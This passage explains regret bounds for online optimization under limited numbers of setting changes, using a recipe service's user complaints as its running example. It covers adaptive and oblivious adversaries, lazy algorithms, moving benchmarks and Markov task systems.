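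An extension gives each setting its own budget of changes, so a fairness threshold can stay fixed for months while an internal mixing rate changes daily. It assumes that the total loss is the sum of separate losses for each setting or group of settings, with no interaction between groups.

### Complaints that react to the service

A different algorithm might improve on T/√M with the same number of changes, depending on whether complaints change in response to what the service does.

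Chen, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Minimax Regret of Switching-Constrained Online Convex Optimization*, study an adaptive adversary, who sees the deployed settings before choosing the loss. The adversary can keep the same loss until the service changes its settings, then choose a new one. With K changes, the game has about K rounds, each counting as T/K ordinary steps. The adversary can force regret of order √K over K ordinary rounds, so the total is of order (T/K) · √K = T/√K. No algorithm can do better than this order, and the guarantee of Randomized Lazy OGD matches it. The proof of that guarantee covers an adaptive adversary because it uses only the maximum slope and the waiting times.

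An oblivious adversary fixes all the losses beforehand. Sherman and Koren (2021), in *Lazy OCO*, give an algorithm for this case with d settings and an average of at most S changes. Its regret, leaving out movement costs, is at most

2DG√T + √d · DGT/(2S).

With T = 1,000,000 steps and S = 1,000 changes, for example, this regret bound is 2,500, compared with 44,700 for Randomized Lazy OGD. The paper also proves that no algorithm can achieve regret below order T/S. Since regret of order √T is unavoidable even with unlimited changes, allowing more than about √T changes helps little.

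Their algorithm chooses the settings that minimise the sum of all past losses, a stabilising term and a random linear term. A new loss would normally move the minimum slightly, so the algorithm proposes an adjustment to the random term that cancels the new gradient and leaves the minimum where it was. It accepts this adjustment with a probability meant to preserve the random term's distribution. Otherwise, it draws a new random term and changes the settings. If the random term has standard deviation σ, the probability that the settings change in any step is at most G/(2σ). When G = 1, a σ of 500 therefore gives at most one change per thousand steps on average.

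The proof has a gap when losses are not linear. It assumes that subtracting the gradient from the random term only shifts the term's normal distribution, but the gradient depends on the deployed settings, which depend on the random term. Suppose the loss is |w| and the algorithm has seen no other losses yet. A negative random term leads to a positive setting with gradient +1, and a positive term leads to a negative setting with gradient −1. Subtracting the gradient pushes the random term away from zero in both cases, so its distribution becomes wider and is no longer normal. The proof works for linear losses because their gradient is the same everywhere.

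The T/S rate for convex losses can also be obtained without this proof. Sherman and Koren note that designers could restrict the settings to a fine grid and use an older lazy algorithm for the experts problem. This gives the same dependence on T and S. However, the dependence on d is worse, and the algorithm takes too long to compute when there are many settings. Zhang and colleagues cite later work that improves the guarantees for an average budget and does not require smooth losses.

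The rate of T/√M is therefore a limit of the problem only if complaints can react to the service's choices. Cortes and colleagues describe the extra regret from making few changes as unavoidable in an adversarial environment, but when complaints don't react, it comes from their method. They mention that the kind of algorithm Sherman and Koren build on can achieve √T regret with √T changes for linear losses, and defend gradient descent because it needs less computation. Complaints that rise with the season or the news resemble those of an oblivious adversary. A campaign that attacks each new setting is adaptive, and so are users who get used to whatever the service offers and then want something else.

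### What a fixed benchmark misses

The 2026 guarantee for complaints in arbitrary order is regret against one fixed choice, rather than the competitive ratio used in 2020. Designers can now be sure of settling on a good compromise when one exists. In the earlier example of steady complaints about relevance and diversity, gradient descent settles on relevance, whereas the 2020 barrier algorithm alternates forever. The newer method also allows intermediate settings and losses that depend on several settings at once. However, the losses must be convex, which rules out a penalty such as s_i·s_j on its own.

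Algorithms with low regret can still lose far more than necessary when complaints keep changing sides. If the loss is s for 10,000 steps, then 1 − s for the next 10,000, and so on for a million steps, the best fixed setting loses 500,000. Randomized Lazy OGD with 1,000 changes loses about as much, because η is so small that the private copy moves only 0.22 before the complaints reverse. Its regret is therefore low, but someone who moved from one end to the other at each reversal would lose only 99, 1 for each move. In a binary version with two conflicting criteria and a fixing cost of 1, the barrier algorithm would lose about 2 per reversal, or 200 in total.

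If complaints change sides only once, halfway through, the same gradient method does much better than its guarantee. The private copy takes about 44,700 steps to cross the range, and the service loses about 23,000 instead of 500,000.

Regret against a moving benchmark gives a guarantee for such cases. Zhang and colleagues compare their algorithm SAder with every possible sequence of settings and measure each sequence by its path length P, the total distance it moves. SAder chooses its settings before it sees the loss. It runs several copies of gradient descent with step sizes that double from one copy to the next (12 copies for a million steps) and deploys their weighted average. Copies that lose more or move more receive less weight. Its regret, with its own movement included, is of order

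√(T · (1 + P)),

which no algorithm can improve by more than a constant factor. SAder does not need to know P beforehand.

With D = G = 1, the full bound is about 10,200 for the example with one reversal and 47,000 for the one with 99. The average regret still approaches zero if the best settings keep drifting, as long as P grows more slowly than T. If users' preferences move by a fixed amount every month, P grows in proportion to T and the bound no longer guarantees that the average regret approaches zero.

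SAder can change the settings at every step, so it suits a service that is penalised for the size of its changes rather than the number of releases. *Dynamic Regret in Online Convex Optimization with Indicator Switching Costs* (2026) studies a moving benchmark with a fixed penalty for each change. One approach it analyses is to restart a lazy algorithm after every block of k steps. Shorter blocks follow drift more closely but require more releases, because about √k changes per block adds up to about T/√k changes over T steps.

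### Complaints that follow a random process

An adversary is a pessimistic model of changing users. Many changes recur, such as from weekdays to weekends or from term time to holidays, and a service can learn how long each phase usually lasts. In November 2026, Coester and Tudose published a model of such changes, the Markov metrical task system.

The n states, the moving costs and the requests work as in the classical version, but the environment also has a condition x, which takes one of finitely many values. At each step, the environment draws a new condition with probabilities that depend only on the previous condition, and a random request arrives with it. The algorithm sees the condition and the request before it moves. Its benchmark is g*, the lowest average cost per step that any policy can achieve without knowing the future.

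The process is unknown at first, so the algorithm learns from samples. Let D now be the largest moving cost, X the set of conditions, ε the permitted excess cost per step and δ the probability of failure. If there is only one condition, so that requests are independent, a number of samples of order

(D²/ε²) · (n · log(D/ε) + log(n/δ))

is enough to find, in polynomial time, a policy with an average cost of at most g* + ε. With several conditions, the number of samples grows by a factor of about |X|². The algorithm can also learn from a single recorded history, of a length of order

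D²·|X|²·n/ε² + τ·D·|X|/ε,

leaving out logarithms. Here τ is the mixing time, roughly the number of steps after which the process no longer depends on where it started. This last result requires that the process does not run in a strict cycle.

The policy assigns each state a number u for every condition that estimates the future cost from there. It moves to the state with the lowest sum of moving cost, current cost and u. To find u, the algorithm starts at zero and repeatedly recalculates these sums on the samples. It shrinks each result slightly towards zero, because the values may never settle without this.

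The model in Coester and Tudose can describe some complaints that depend on a changing population, though they give caching and bike-sharing as applications and do not discuss complaints. Suppose the recipe service has one setting for experienced cooks and one for beginners, and moving between them carries a penalty of 3. The right setting draws no complaints, and the wrong one adds a penalty of 1 a day. Each day, the majority changes to the other group with probability 0.1.

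Suppose the majority has just changed. Moving today incurs a loss of 3, and there is a 10% chance that the majority will change back and the service will have to move again tomorrow, so the expected loss over the two days is 3.3. Staying incurs a loss of 1 today, and there is a 90% chance that the service will have to move tomorrow, so the expected loss is 3.7. The best policy is therefore to move at once, with an average loss of 0.3 a day. The average is 0.5 for never moving and about 0.43 for a ski-rental rule that waits until the loss from complaints reaches 3. If the loss from moving were more than 5, the best policy would be to stay in one setting permanently.

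The model is hard to apply to larger services because the number of samples and the computing time both grow with n, which is over a million for twenty compatible criteria. Each sample must also contain the cost in every state, which a service does not observe but could estimate from the structure of correlation sets. Moving costs must be equal in both directions, which fits the continuous settings of 2026 but not the 2020 model, where unfixing is free.

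The assumption that the system's choices do not affect its environment is harder to satisfy. Where a bicycle scheme parks its bicycles does not affect the weather, but a recipe service's settings may affect who uses it. If beginners leave because the service caters to experienced cooks, their complaints stop, and a policy that does not account for this effect will treat the drop in complaints as an improvement.
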